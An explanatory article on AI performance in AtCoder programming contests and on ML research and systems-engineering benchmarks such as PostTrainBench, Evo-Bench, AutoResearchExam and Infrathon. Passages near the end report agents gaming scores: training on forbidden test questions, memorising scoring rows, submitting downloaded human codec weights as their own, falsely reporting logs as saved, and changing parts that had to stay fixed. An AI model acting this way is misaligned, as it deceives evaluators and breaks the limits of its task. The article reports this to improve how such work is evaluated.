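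The organiser's formula determines how many points a better solution earns, so a score ratio of seven does not mean seven times the skill. In Food Delivery, a route of length 2,500 scores 1.7 times as much as a route of length 5,000. Without the constant 1,000 in the formula, the ratio would be 2.

Time is a more meaningful measure of the margin. Psyho guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match the AI system's score, but stressed that this was hard to predict, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). The result is more impressive because the organisers had chosen a problem meant to favour humans.

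The day after the heuristic final ended, OpenAI's system also won the algorithm final, AtCoder's championship for exact-answer problems. It solved all five problems in seven hours and scored 8,300 points, against 4,300 for the runner-up, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports. Two of the problems were not solved by any human. The system needed about three hours for one of the hardest problems and, by 안's account, nearly six hours and five wrong submissions for another.

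Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said the system combined a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small scaffold that let it use more computing power during the contest. So extra computation also helps with exact-answer problems. He added that OpenAI could not have solved most of these problems six months earlier.

### Which kind of contest AI systems won first

The table puts the main results in order. The ICPC is a programming contest for university teams.

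| Date | Heuristic contests | Exact-answer contests |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | – | OpenAI narrowly misses a bronze medal at the International Olympiad in Informatics |
| May 2025 | Sakana AI places 21st among more than 1,000 entrants | – |
| Mid-2025 | OpenAI comes second in AtCoder's final | OpenAI reaches gold-medal level at the Olympiad, behind only five of 330 contestants |
| September 2025 | – | OpenAI solves all 12 problems at the ICPC finals, where the best human team solves 11 |
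| December 2025 | Sakana AI wins the 58th AtCoder Heuristic Contest | – |
| July 2026 | OpenAI wins AtCoder's final | OpenAI wins AtCoder's final |

The exact-answer contests and the heuristic final had different opponents, so the order of OpenAI's wins doesn't show which kind was easier. OpenAI outscored every university team at the ICPC ten months before it won the heuristic final. But the ICPC is for students and the Olympiad is for school pupils, while AtCoder's finals bring together 12 of the best competitors in the world.

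AtCoder's two finals are a fairer comparison, and the order is reversed there. Understanding AI reports that OpenAI's models were not good enough to compete in the algorithm final in 2025, the year one of them nearly won the heuristic final. This fits the 2024 prediction by Veličković and colleagues that AI systems would reach the top sooner in heuristic contests. In 2026 OpenAI won both finals within days of each other, so any lead in heuristic contests was short.

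Exact-answer contests may have been easier than heuristic contests for AI products that anyone can buy. AtCoder's *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC and ARC* (2024) tightened a ban on AI in its lower-level exact-answer contests but left the top series, the AtCoder Grand Contest, open because AtCoder planned to set problems there that AI could not solve. Less than a year later, in September 2025, AtCoder apologised in *We will hold AtCoder Grand Contest 073* (2025) because an AI system had solved one of the problems. *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC, ARC and AGC* (2025) then extended the restrictions to the top series. AtCoder did not ban AI from short heuristic contests until August 2026. These dates are rough evidence of difficulty, because AtCoder also considers how much code competitors have to write and how much they enjoy the contests.

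These results therefore give little reason to think that heuristic contests were the harder test. The contests were more informative for a while, because placings such as 154th, 21st or second show gradual progress that a list of solved problems can hide. But 안 reports that the winning score in the 2026 heuristic final was close to the maximum of 50 billion points. If so, that problem left little room to distinguish stronger systems, whereas the hardest exact-answer problems still took the AI system hours.

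Progress in heuristic and exact-answer contests may also have a common cause. According to The Decoder, OpenAI says it did not train its systems specifically for each competition, so general improvements in reasoning and more computing power could explain most of the record. In that case, heuristic results add little to a forecast that already includes exact-answer results. Every win in the table came in a contest that lasted two days or less.

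### AtCoder's rules and the price of attempts

In June 2025, AtCoder (2025) banned competitors from using scripts to generate many candidate programs with AI and select among them by score. Its example was a script that sends the same prompt 100 times and compares the outputs. The ban limits how much a contest result can depend on computing power. Competitors could still ask an AI system for ideas, have it write code and manually request a new version if the code had a bug.

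The concern was that contests would become "pay-to-win". AtCoder called the rule a preventive measure and applied it to both short and long contests. It still allowed competitors to use Optuna, which tunes numerical settings automatically, without generative AI. Someone using Optuna still devises the method and leaves only the settings to the computer. The rule was based on the assumption that competitors could supply the insight and that the main threat was easy trial and error.

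That assumption held for about a year. By July 2026, some ordinary chat services were testing and improving programs by themselves after a single prompt, according to AtCoder's *Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC* (2026), so competitors could break the rule without knowing. AtCoder's *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* (2026) therefore banned generative AI from short contests from 29 August, except for translating the problem and for basic code completion.

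AtCoder's reasons have also changed. It no longer treats volume as the only advantage of AI systems, and now says they can develop solution ideas at a high level as well as generate and improve code. It still worries that expensive subscriptions buy stronger models, longer reasoning and more attempts. The boundary between computing power and insight has become less clear, because a model that reasons for longer may be using the extra computation to find a better idea.

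For long contests, AtCoder plans separate divisions, with separate ratings, for people who use AI and people who don't. Systems built to solve these contests, such as ALE-Agent, would stay banned from both, according to AtCoder's survey of competitors. AtCoder is also considering an official AI service with a fixed spending limit for each competitor.

A fixed limit on computing power would make contests more useful as a proxy for research. ALE-Bench lets AI systems use unlimited computing power while developing a program, so its rankings reflect both a system's quality and its budget. The $11 and $100 versions of ALE-Agent used the same model and the same expert advice but differed by 615 points. Reporting scores at several budgets would show how quickly an AI system's advantage shrinks when attempts are scarce, as they are in most machine learning research.

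### Whether contest rankings predict research rankings

The most direct test of the prediction claim would compare many models' rankings on heuristic contests, exact-answer contests and research benchmarks. No published study appears to do this. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, hosts results from the ALE-Bench leaderboard, so part of the data is available.

*SimpleEvol* (2026) uses language models to design heuristics and rates each model's general ability with four benchmarks, including LiveCodeBench, which consists of exact-answer programming problems. It argues that heuristic design needs the skills those benchmarks cover. That assumption is plausible, but a correlation study would have to test it.

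The closest published comparison is *Benchmarking Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Parent Selection in Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression* (2026). The study used a program that evolves formulas to fit data, and had LLMs write the rule for choosing which formulas to combine next. It measured the rank correlation between how well each model's rule worked and the model's score on general benchmarks. Rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

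Models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, had a correlation of 1.00 with their formulas' median fit to the training data but only 0.6 with the median fit to unseen data. Research usually depends on the fit to unseen data, which the benchmark predicted much less well. The study calls the comparison exploratory, and some models lacked scores on some benchmarks.

Even a strong correlation between contest results and research performance might only reflect models' general ability. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) analysed 19 models on five common benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation, meaning that models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others. None of the five is a heuristic contest or a research benchmark. A useful study would compare models of similar general ability to test whether those with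 better contest results also do better research.

Models rank differently on short and long heuristic contests. Imajuku and colleagues list one-attempt results for 12 models, and the rank correlation between the models' averages on short and long contests works out to about 0.65. Gemini 2.5 Pro came second on the short problems and tied for ninth on the long ones. Some of the difference is probably noise, since there are only 23 short problems and 17 long ones. But if long contests are the better model of research, a ranking based on short contests could be misleading.

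## Experiments on machine learning tasks that come with a score

The clearest test of whether contest skill carries over to research would be to give the same AI systems both kinds of work. *OPT-BENCH* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came close to this by testing 19 language models on 20 machine learning tasks from Kaggle and ten classical NP-hard problems. The Kaggle tasks include forecasting bike rental demand, and the NP-hard problems include finding the largest loop through a network that visits each of its points exactly once.

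### The same models on both kinds of task

Each model began with a working but mediocre solution and had up to 20 steps to improve it. At every step it saw its earlier solutions, their scores and any error messages. As a control, each model also made attempts without seeing this history. If a model does better with its history, it is learning from its results and not just benefiting from extra tries.

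Human work set the upper reference point: gold-medal solutions on Kaggle, and hand-written heuristics such as simulated annealing on the NP-hard problems. Li, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the distance to that point a model covered:

progress = (model's score − starting score) / (expert's score − starting score)

The table gives results after 20 steps for five of the 19 models. "Wins" are the tasks on which a model did better with its history than without it.

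| Model | Kaggle wins | Kaggle progress | NP-hard wins | NP-hard progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18 of 20 | 0.61 | 4 of 10 | 0.47 |
| o3-mini | 13 of 20 | 0.65 | 5 of 10 | 0.73 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 14 of 20 | 0.53 | 7 of 10 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 Thinking | 11 of 20 | 0.60 | 5 of 10 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 6 of 20 | 0.15 | 8 of 10 | 0.21 |

GPT-4o used feedback very well on the Kaggle tasks but gained nothing from it on the NP-hard problems. Together, the ten leading models won 138 of 200 comparisons (69%) on the Kaggle tasks and 56 of 100 on the NP-hard problems. The counts for individual models are weaker evidence, because a model that learned nothing from its history would still win at least 14 of 20 tasks about 6% of the time.

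Li, Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of feedback. A model can tell from an accuracy figure whether it is moving in the right direction, but not from a message that a loop is invalid. The models often discarded the whole loop and started again, whereas a person would repair the one broken link.

Models that did well on one kind of task tended to do well on the other. The rank correlation between the two progress scores is about 0.69 across all 19 models. Among the ten leading models it is only about 0.48, and a correlation of that size could easily be chance with so few models. So most of the agreement comes from the gap between strong and weak models, as expected if general ability explains it.

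OPT-BENCH is a flawed test of the analogy with heuristic contests because the models could not write programs for its NP-hard problems, as contestants do. They wrote programs for the Kaggle tasks, but for the NP-hard problems they had to write out the answer itself, such as a list of points in order. When models wrote programs for such problems in ALE-Bench, their ratings rose sharply with feedback and further attempts. The models' poor use of feedback in OPT-BENCH may therefore come from the ban on programs rather than from the problems.

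OPT-BENCH also can't show whether gains on the Kaggle tasks were real, because the models got feedback from the same held-out data used for their final score. The models date from 2024 and 2025. It is reasonable to conclude that the same models succeed on both kinds of task to a similar degree, and that a model's use of feedback on one kind doesn't predict its use of feedback on the other when the format changes this much.

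### Comparisons with human experts

Two benchmarks from 2024 were the first to compare AI agents with people on machine learning work. RE-Bench, by Wijk and colleagues at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared agents with 61 human experts on seven open-ended research engineering tasks. The best agents scored about four times as high as the experts with a budget of two hours, but the experts scored about twice as high as the agents with 32 hours. Each human attempt lasted eight hours, so the 32-hour figure describes the best of several attempts rather than one long project.

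As with ALE-Agent in short and long contests, agents quickly reached decent solutions, but people gained more from additional time. METR has since used RE-Bench as one input to its time horizons, which express AI ability as the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes skilled people.

OpenAI's MLE-Bench tests agents on 75 Kaggle competitions and compares their results with each contest's medal thresholds. The best agent in the original study reached at least the bronze threshold in about 17% of them. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that later work with more elaborate scaffolds reached medal level in up to 47%.

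Rank and colleagues set agents a task closer to what AI companies do. The agents do post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model, which only continues text, into an assistant that follows instructions. In each run, an agent gets one of four small raw models, one of seven tests to improve it on, and ten hours with a single H100, a high-end GPU. It has internet access but no starter code or training data. Each agent faces all 28 combinations of model and test.

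A mistake in model training can waste hours, compared with seconds for a bad test in Food Delivery. In one published run, Claude Opus 4.5 set out to improve a model's programming and began training on 203,178 examples. It had underestimated the training time, and the run hit a time limit after 5 hours and 43 minutes, when it was 38% complete. This used more than half of the time budget. Opus 4.5 then cut the data to 20,000 examples, and later used 30,000. The model's share of correct answers rose from zero to 37.3%.

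In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, had a weighted average of 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the official versions of the same models. In newer results, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports 36.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The table shows GPT-5.6 Sol's scores by test.

| Test | Raw models | Trained by GPT-5.6 Sol | Official versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software functions | 1.5 | 94.4 | 85.0 |
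| School mathematics | 20.4 | 69.5 | 87.0 |
| Short programs | 12.8 | 64.0 | 71.5 |
| Graduate science questions | 8.5 | 30.1 | 36.2 |
| Health advice | 9.5 | 27.4 | 43.3 |
| Competition mathematics | 1.7 | 7.5 | 29.2 |
| Creative writing | 1.3 | 26.4 | 70.2 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 36.2 | 51.1 |

The agent beat the official models on tasks whose correct answers have a rigid form, but fell far short in creative writing and hard mathematics. Much of the early gain comes from teaching a model to answer in the expected format. The raw models reach 18.1% without training if the prompt contains a few worked examples. Rank and colleagues predicted that agents would reach about 30% fairly easily in this way, but would need harder techniques to go further, such as reinforcement learning or copying the behaviour of stronger models.

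Unlike RE-Bench's experts, the official models are not a matched human baseline. Companies spend thousands of GPU-hours on post-training to make a model good at many tasks, while an agent in PostTrainBench trains a model for a single test. A fairer comparison would give a human engineer the same GPU, the same ten hours and the same narrow goal.

In *Evo-Bench*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared agents with human engineers at designing the scaffold around a language model. The model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, stayed fixed. An agent had 48 hours and up to 20 rounds to rewrite the scaffold, and could test each version on 160 visible tasks. The researchers then tested the final version on 448 hidden tasks. The human baseline combined three scaffolds that engineers had built for the three kinds of task.

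| Hidden tasks | Starting scaffold | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | Built by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 11.7 | 44.5 | 46.5 | 46.7 |
| Office work | 38.4 | 41.6 | 39.7 | 43.9 |
| General tasks | 48.4 | 59.4 | 56.3 | 56.3 |
| Overall | 29.7 | 46.3 | 45.8 | 47.5 |

The best agents came within about two points of the human scaffolds overall, but these are single runs, and a gap that small could reverse on a repeat. Huang and colleagues also chose tasks in a way that favoured large gains. They started with 2,329 candidates, dropped those where better scaffolds didn't raise scores, and preferred those where scores rose most.

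### Longer runs

The experts were ahead at 32 hours, but newer agents may not stall as earlier ones did. Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam*, published in September 2026, gives agents 24 hours on each of 29 machine learning research tasks. An agent may submit as often as it likes and sees its score on validation data each time, but never its score on the hidden test data.

The tasks use different units, so Bespoke Labs converts every result to a reward between 0 and 1. For accuracy, let d₀ be the error rate of a trivial solution, d_ref that of a strong reference solution, and d the agent's. When the trivial solution earns a reward of 0, the reward is

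u / (1 + u), where u = log(d₀ / d) / log(d₀ / d_ref)

Suppose the trivial solution is 80% accurate and the reference is 90% accurate. An agent that matches the reference gets u = 1 and a reward of 0.5. An agent with 95% accuracy has halved the error again, so it gets u = 2 and a reward of 0.67. Each halving of the error adds the same amount to u.

The ranking rewards speed as well as quality. It averages the hidden reward of an agent's best submission over the whole run:

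average = Σ rᵢ Δtᵢ / T

Here rᵢ is the hidden reward the agent held during interval i, Δtᵢ is the interval's length, and T is the total time. "Best" means best on validation data, since the agent can't use the hidden score to choose.

On average, GPT-6 Astra led for about the first three hours, and then Claude Fable 5.1 overtook it. By hour 22, Fable 5.1 also had a narrow lead in the time-weighted average. The result improved after the twelfth hour in about 79% of runs with Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. On the 22 tasks that don't need a GPU, Claude Opus 5 finished with an average reward of 0.59, above the 0.5 that a strong reference solution typically gets.

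Agents in 2026 therefore use long budgets on at least some tasks, but PostTrainBench and Evo-Bench found that agents persisted less. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours of post-training, and several agents quit after two or three. Most agents in Evo-Bench stopped before their 20 rounds were up because their code was invalid or they were no longer making progress.

None of these newer experiments had people working under the same time limits, so they can't show whether the crossover that RE-Bench found at around eight hours has moved or disappeared.

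Results also vary between repeat runs. In PostTrainBench, GPT-5.2 averaged 52.5% on function calling with a standard deviation of 40.8 points, so some runs nearly solved the task and others barely improved the model it was training. Li, Yang and colleagues found that agents did not consistently reproduce their best behaviour in AI research and development tasks. Ranking competitors in a heuristic contest by their best submission would hide this inconsistency.

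### Tuning known methods and finding new ones

Most of the measured gains came from already published methods. Every agent in PostTrainBench relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers. Only Claude models added reinforcement learning, always as a second stage. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 33% of tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%. Agents wrote up to ten versions of a training script, changing the data, the format and the numerical settings but not the method.

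TrainExplorer, a scaffold for the same benchmark, is designed to break this habit. It first reads from a library of more than 300 papers and lists candidate ways to build data and train. It then changes one component at a time, so that it can attribute any change in the score to that component. Using the same underlying model, TrainExplorer changed its training objective or data source from one run to the next 37.5% of the time, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code, Anthropic's ordinary coding tool.

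TrainExplorer scored 39.0% and Claude Code 31.7%. In tests on the smallest of the four models, removing the reading stage lowered the score by 5.3 points, and removing the one-change-at-a-time rule lowered it by 3.6. The gain therefore comes partly from which methods the agent considers. Those methods were unfamiliar to the agent but already in the literature, so the result shows better use of existing knowledge rather than invention.

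Early choices can also limit a long run. *Athanor* (2026) describes a team of agents that worked on post-training for several days. In the last two days, no step that led to the submitted model brought in new training data. The late gains came from averaging the team's models and from training them on their own answers. All the models the team merged descended from one choice of data in the first hour, so each merge combined closely related models. The agents read samples of their data but rarely checked whether the answers were correct. One agent noticed that some of the data looked like noise and planned a filter, but never ran it.

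AutoResearchExam used a language model to classify 200 sampled rounds per agent by whether they only changed the settings of an existing method or did more. Rounds that only changed settings made up 55.5% of the sample for GPT-5.6 Sol, 27.5% for GPT-6 Astra, and about 7% for Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. The Claude models may have done more tuning than these figures show, because the figures count only submissions and these models sometimes tried several variants on their own data before submitting.

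In AutoResearchExam, models that made more submissions did not tend to get better hidden results. The correlation across models was −0.26, which is weak, especially with so few models. This doesn't conflict with ALE-Bench, where ALE-Agent scored much higher when it made more attempts, because that comparison held the model fixed. When each attempt is slow, the quality of the attempts appears to separate AI systems better than their number does.

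In another experiment, Bespoke Labs measured what a long run produces by condensing the insights from agents' long runs into one sentence and giving it to an agent as a hint for a single short run of 200 turns. Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.441 in a short run without the hint, 0.547 with it and 0.592 after the full run. The hint therefore produced about 70% of the full run's gain for Opus 5, and nearly all of it for Muse Spark 1.3.

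A single sentence can't contain hundreds of tuned settings, so much of the gain must have come from a few ideas that are easy to state once someone has found them. Some may be as simple as the name of a suitable published method, but the result still weakens the view that hill-climbing on machine learning tasks amounts to collecting many small, unrelated improvements.

GPT-5.6 Sol made ordinary changes to its scaffold in Evo-Bench. The starting scaffold could only run commands, and GPT-5.6 Sol added tools for searching and reading web pages, checks on spreadsheet values, and a guard against sending emails that the user wanted only as drafts. The large gain on search tasks came mostly from adding such missing parts. When changes for one kind of task hurt another, GPT-5.6 Sol gave each kind its own instructions instead of finding a design that worked for all. Huang and colleagues think agents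 still trailed the human scaffolds on search and office work because the agents did not redesign their scaffolds more deeply.

People also learn from one project to the next. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) let five agents keep their earlier code, hypotheses and procedures across nine families of related tasks. Retained experience helped them reach strong solutions sooner, but only Claude Sonnet 4.6 got substantially better final results.

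### How much of the gain survives on hidden data

Andrej Karpathy, a machine learning researcher, published autoresearch, a project that runs research as a hill-climbing loop. A coding agent edits the training script of a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the edit if the score improves. That allows 12 experiments an hour, or 96 in an eight-hour night. If none of the 96 edits had any real effect, the best-scoring one would still look about 2.5 standard errors better by chance.

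Some agents also exploit the visible score in ways unrelated to luck. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) ran an autoresearch loop on recordings of Quran recitation. The task was to write a program that detects and divides the recited passages. Four agent set-ups made 12 runs in total, each from an empty file. All 12 produced a working program that beat the empty starting point by 3 to 25 times on held-out data, and the strongest runs found a standard alignment method without being told about it.

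One agent restricted itself to general methods even when that lowered its score. Another memorised the rows that determined its score. Each agent behaved the same way in all its runs, so judging by the visible score alone would have favoured the one that memorised.

PostTrainBench can't measure this kind of loss well, because the visible and final tests are nearly the same. In the run described above, Opus 4.5 checked its model on 150 of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a programming test. TrainExplorer keeps the version with the highest visible score and then retests it three times on the same test. The retests average out randomness in the model's answers, but the version still has an advantage because it was selected on those same questions.

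That advantage matters most on small tests. In one comparison, TrainExplorer's best visible score in competition mathematics rose from 13.3% after five hours to 33.3% after ten. The test has 30 questions, so the score rose from four correct answers to ten, and each figure is the best of several readings.

Some agents in PostTrainBench trained on the test questions, which the rules forbid. Rank and colleagues used a language model to check each run, and it flagged 23 runs or parts of runs across five agents. Claude Opus 4.6, the highest scorer, received 12 flags in 84 runs. Flagged runs receive the raw model's score, so violations that the checker catches don't improve an agent's ranking.

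Evo-Bench allows a rough estimate of how much survives, because its visible and hidden tasks are separate but matched in difficulty. Huang and colleagues report each agent's best visible score so far, averaged over the rounds. The best visible score at the end must be at least as high as that average. If the starting scaffold scored about 29.7 on the visible tasks, as it did on the hidden ones, the visible gains and the surviving shares are roughly these:

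| Agent | Visible gain, at least | Hidden gain | Share that survived, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.4 | 16.6 | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.7 | 16.1 | 74% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 65% |

Between a fifth and a third of the visible gain disappeared, or more. Selection on 160 tasks probably accounts for part of the loss. Harmful late changes account for another part, because the hidden test used each agent's last scaffold rather than its best. A careful engineer would have gone back to an earlier version, and an agent could learn to do the same.

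The improved scaffolds mostly reflected general skill rather than quirks of one model. When Huang and colleagues replaced the underlying model and repeated the experiment with two agents, overall scores again rose in every case. However, with GLM-5.2 as the underlying model, Qwen3.7-Max's scaffold lowered the score on general tasks from 73.4 to 46.9, while improving scores in the other two categories.

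AutoResearchExam measures the loss directly. For each model, Bespoke Labs averages the validation reward V and the hidden reward T over all tasks, each weighted by time, and calculates

relative gap = (V − T) / max(|V|, |T|)

If V is 0.50 and T is 0.45, for example, the gap is 10%. Bespoke Labs cautions that a gap alone doesn't prove overfitting, since the hidden data may be harder. The clearest sign of overfitting is a hidden score that drops when the validation score rises, as happened with Fable 5.1 on a task about making a language model run faster on ordinary processors.

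The same concern determines how far automated hill-climbing can go in AI safety research. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes nine automated researchers that worked in parallel on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. Each started from a different research direction, so the agents did not choose among all possible directions unaided. They tried to raise the "performance gap recovered", the share of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's full potential that the training method closes.

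Anthropic concludes that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing metrics that agents can optimize without overfitting. If that is right, people's work will become more like that of a heuristic contest's organiser, who chooses the problem, writes the scoring formula and keeps some test cases secret.

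## Experiments and contests in making systems faster

Sound metrics are easiest to design in performance engineering, where running time and a correctness check cover most of the goal. The claim that contests resemble research and engineering therefore looks strongest here, and the evidence ranges from single calculations to whole web services.

### Faster parts and faster wholes

In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported early production gains from AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models rewrite a program many times, building on the versions that score best. One of the resulting programs, a rule for assigning jobs to machines, recovered about 0.7% of the computing capacity in Google's data centres. AlphaEvolve also made one calculation in the training of Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by about 1%.

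The gap between 23% and 1% follows from Amdahl's law. If one part takes up a share p of the total running time, and an engineer makes that part s times as fast, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Making that calculation 1.23 times as fast saved 1% of the training time, so the calculation must have taken about 5% of it. Even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%. A contest program has no such limit, because the competitor controls all of the code that counts toward the score.

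Anthropic tests each of its new models on a similar task, speeding up code that trains a small AI model. The speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. A person with more time might go much further, so the newer model isn't necessarily 13 times as good as a person. The size of a speed-up also depends on how slow the original code was. The trend is more informative, since models went from below the human target to far above it within a year.

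AI agents have also done well in contests for writing GPU kernels, the small programs that run on a GPU. *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* (Kamahori, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest with 245 submissions. The SyFI team placed first and third in two "full-agent" categories and second in an "agent-assisted" category. Coding agents using Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 wrote every line of the three entries. The full-agent categories may have compared agents only with other agents, so those results don't show that agents beat human kernel engineers.

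### Infrathon

Real infrastructure work involves much more than single kernels. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Infrathon*, published in November, tested agents on 25 tasks drawn from the software that trains AI models and runs them for users. The tasks come in three sizes:

- Operator tasks (11) cover one calculation or data transfer, such as multiplying matrices of 8-bit numbers.
- Module tasks (5) cover one component of a larger process, such as compressing the data that a video model keeps in memory.
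- System tasks (9) cover a whole training run or service, such as scheduling the requests that many coding agents send to one language model.

Agents had 12 hours for each operator task and 24 hours for each of the others. Six models each attempted every task once, for a total of 150 runs. An agent could test its work on public cases and submit it for scoring on private ones. Before scoring, another AI model checked that the submission followed the instructions. Many tasks measure speed directly, for example in trillions of calculations per second, but some training tasks measure the gain in a model's accuracy per hour of training.

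Hu and colleagues reserved 11,376 GPU-hours for the evaluation's 150 runs, about 76 per run. The machines that scored the submissions took 59% of those hours.

Claude Opus 5.5 finished first on 17 tasks, GPT-6 Astra on six, and GPT-6.1 Sol and Qwen 3.8 Flash on one each. The overall winner depended on the time allowed. GPT-6 Astra had the best average ranking after a quarter of the time, but Claude Opus 5.5 had overtaken it by the halfway point. On three tasks, the leader at halfway did not finish first. There was only one run per task, so luck may have affected both the early and final rankings.

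In 135 of the 150 runs, the agent improved its best score during the second half. Some of these improvements could be luck, because agents saw their private scores, could submit again, and were judged only on their best score. These were therefore public scores in AtCoder's sense. If an agent learned nothing and made equally many, equally good submissions in each half, its best submission would come in the second half about half the time, or in about 75 runs. That is well below 135, so most of the late progress was probably real.

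The late gains were usually small, with a median of about 3%, but 33 runs gained more than 10%. In 51 runs, the agent set a new best score after going at least a quarter of its time budget without one, so a long period without progress did not mean that an agent had run out of ideas. Qwen 3.8 Flash, for example, was stuck at 6.05 for nearly seven hours on one task and then reached 8.58.

Infrathon shows that current agents keep improving for a day, but not whether people would improve faster, because Hu and colleagues did not give human engineers the same tasks and time limits.

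### One long run or four short ones

Hu and colleagues also compared two ways to use the same computing time. An agent either worked on a task once for the full time, or started from scratch four times for a quarter of the time each, with only the best result counting. They tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra this way on six tasks, two of each size.

| Task size | Full run | Four short runs | Best short run, relative to the full run | Median share of time to reach 90% of the final score, all models |
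|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 12 hours | 3 hours each | 103% | 25% |
| Module | 24 hours | 6 hours each | 97% | 12% |
| System | 24 hours | 6 hours each | 77% | 41% |

The last column comes from the 150 main runs. It is consistent with the comparison, because agents needed a larger share of their time on whole systems.

When an agent is optimizing a whole system, one long run might achieve more than several short ones. Suppose a training step has four parts that take 4, 3, 2 and 1 seconds, and an agent needs six hours to find the slowest part it hasn't yet improved and halve its time. In 24 hours it halves all four, which cuts the step from 10 seconds to 5. Four separate six-hour runs would each halve the same 4-second part, so each would end with an 8-second step, which is 62.5% as fast as the long run's.

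An operator has fewer parts to fix in sequence, so an agent may reach a good design within three hours. The result then depends on which design it happened to choose. Four independent attempts give it four chances to choose well, and they can run in parallel and finish in a quarter of the time.

A heuristic contest is more like an operator task because its program is small and its tests are quick, and ALE-Agent's wide search also gained from many separate attempts. Infrathon therefore suggests that contest results are a better guide to how well AI systems can speed up a single calculation than to how well they can improve a whole training system. If so, an AI system could win contests and still need much more time, or much better planning, for large codebases.

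The evidence for this is thin, because each percentage in the comparison summarises only four pairs of results. A figure of 103% is best read as a tie. The results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 did better with short runs on both operator tasks, while GPT-6 Astra did better with long runs on all six tasks.

The scoring scales also differ. A GPU's maximum speed limits how far apart two good kernels can be in speed. One of the two system tasks scores improvement per hour of training, which has no such limit, so its results can vary more. This might exaggerate the gap between 103% and 77%, but it wouldn't explain why the long run won all four comparisons on systems.

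Slow measurement may also be part of the cause. An agent that has to train a model to test an idea can run only a few tests in six hours. If so, slow feedback would distinguish systems engineering from contests as much as the size of the code does.

These results also make short benchmarks harder to interpret. In InferenceBench, agents set up and tune a complete service that answers requests to a language model. The main experiments allow two hours, less than the six-hour runs that did poorly on Infrathon's system tasks. InferenceBench also includes runs of up to eight hours, which can show whether the results change when agents have more time. SWE-Perf and PERFOPT-Bench test another skill that contests leave out, making existing code repositories run faster.

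### A codec that beat the human design

The most striking result in Infrathon came from a module task. A video model stores numbers computed from earlier frames, called its key-value cache, to keep later frames consistent with them. The cache uses a lot of GPU memory, so a codec compresses it.

The human-designed codec sorts the stored vectors into 256 groups. For each vector, it saves the group and a rough version of the difference from the group's centre, in which every number is zero, plus a fixed amount or minus a fixed amount. It uses two bits per number. Three possible values need at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits on average with an ideal code, so the codec wastes at least a fifth of the space it uses for these numbers.

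Claude Opus 5.5 kept the grouping of vectors but changed how the codec stores the differences. Its codec first applies principal component analysis, a rotation that concentrates most of the variation in a few numbers. It then rounds the numbers in sequence, choosing each rounded value based on its neighbours, and gives shorter codes to the most common values.

Hu and colleagues compared the two codecs on 200 new prompts for each of two video models. Claude's codec compressed the cache by an average factor of 19.86, compared with 6.82 for the human codec, and its videos were closer to those generated without compression. For one model, image fidelity improved by an average of 5.2 decibels, which means the squared pixel error was about a third as large. The task's own tests did not include these prompts, so overfitting is unlikely to explain the results.

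Claude's first valid submission, a simple codec, scored 5.80 on a measure that combines compression and video quality, below the human codec's 6.82. Its next submission used the rotation and the shorter codes and scored 14.07. Improvements in the remaining submissions doubled the score to 28.45.

Hu and colleagues describe this as knowledge discovery. The techniques were already familiar in data compression, so the achievement was recognising that they suited this problem and making them work together. That is useful engineering, and probably closer to a strong contest entry than to a new theory. The comparison also favours Claude, which had 24 hours of feedback on this exact score, while the human designers were not optimising for it.

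### Where the agents went wrong

Hu and colleagues describe five submissions that the checking model rejected for breaking the task's rules:

- Claude Opus 5.5 downloaded the human codec's weights from the internet and submitted them as its own.
- Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each added up numbers before rounding them in a task that required rounding first.
- DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reported that logs were saved before the computer had finished writing them to disk.
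- GLM 5.3 Flash replaced part of a model that had to stay unchanged.

The change in the order of rounding is the most instructive case. On every public test, both models' errors were below 40% of the permitted amount, so a scorer that checked only outputs would probably have accepted the code. Heuristic contests rarely have this problem because they accept any program that obeys the published limits and prints valid answers, whereas an engineer also has to meet requirements that no test covers.

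GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the six models under test, checked its own submissions as well as its competitors'. After a rejection, the agents corrected their code or returned to an earlier version, so the review prevented some violations from affecting the scores.

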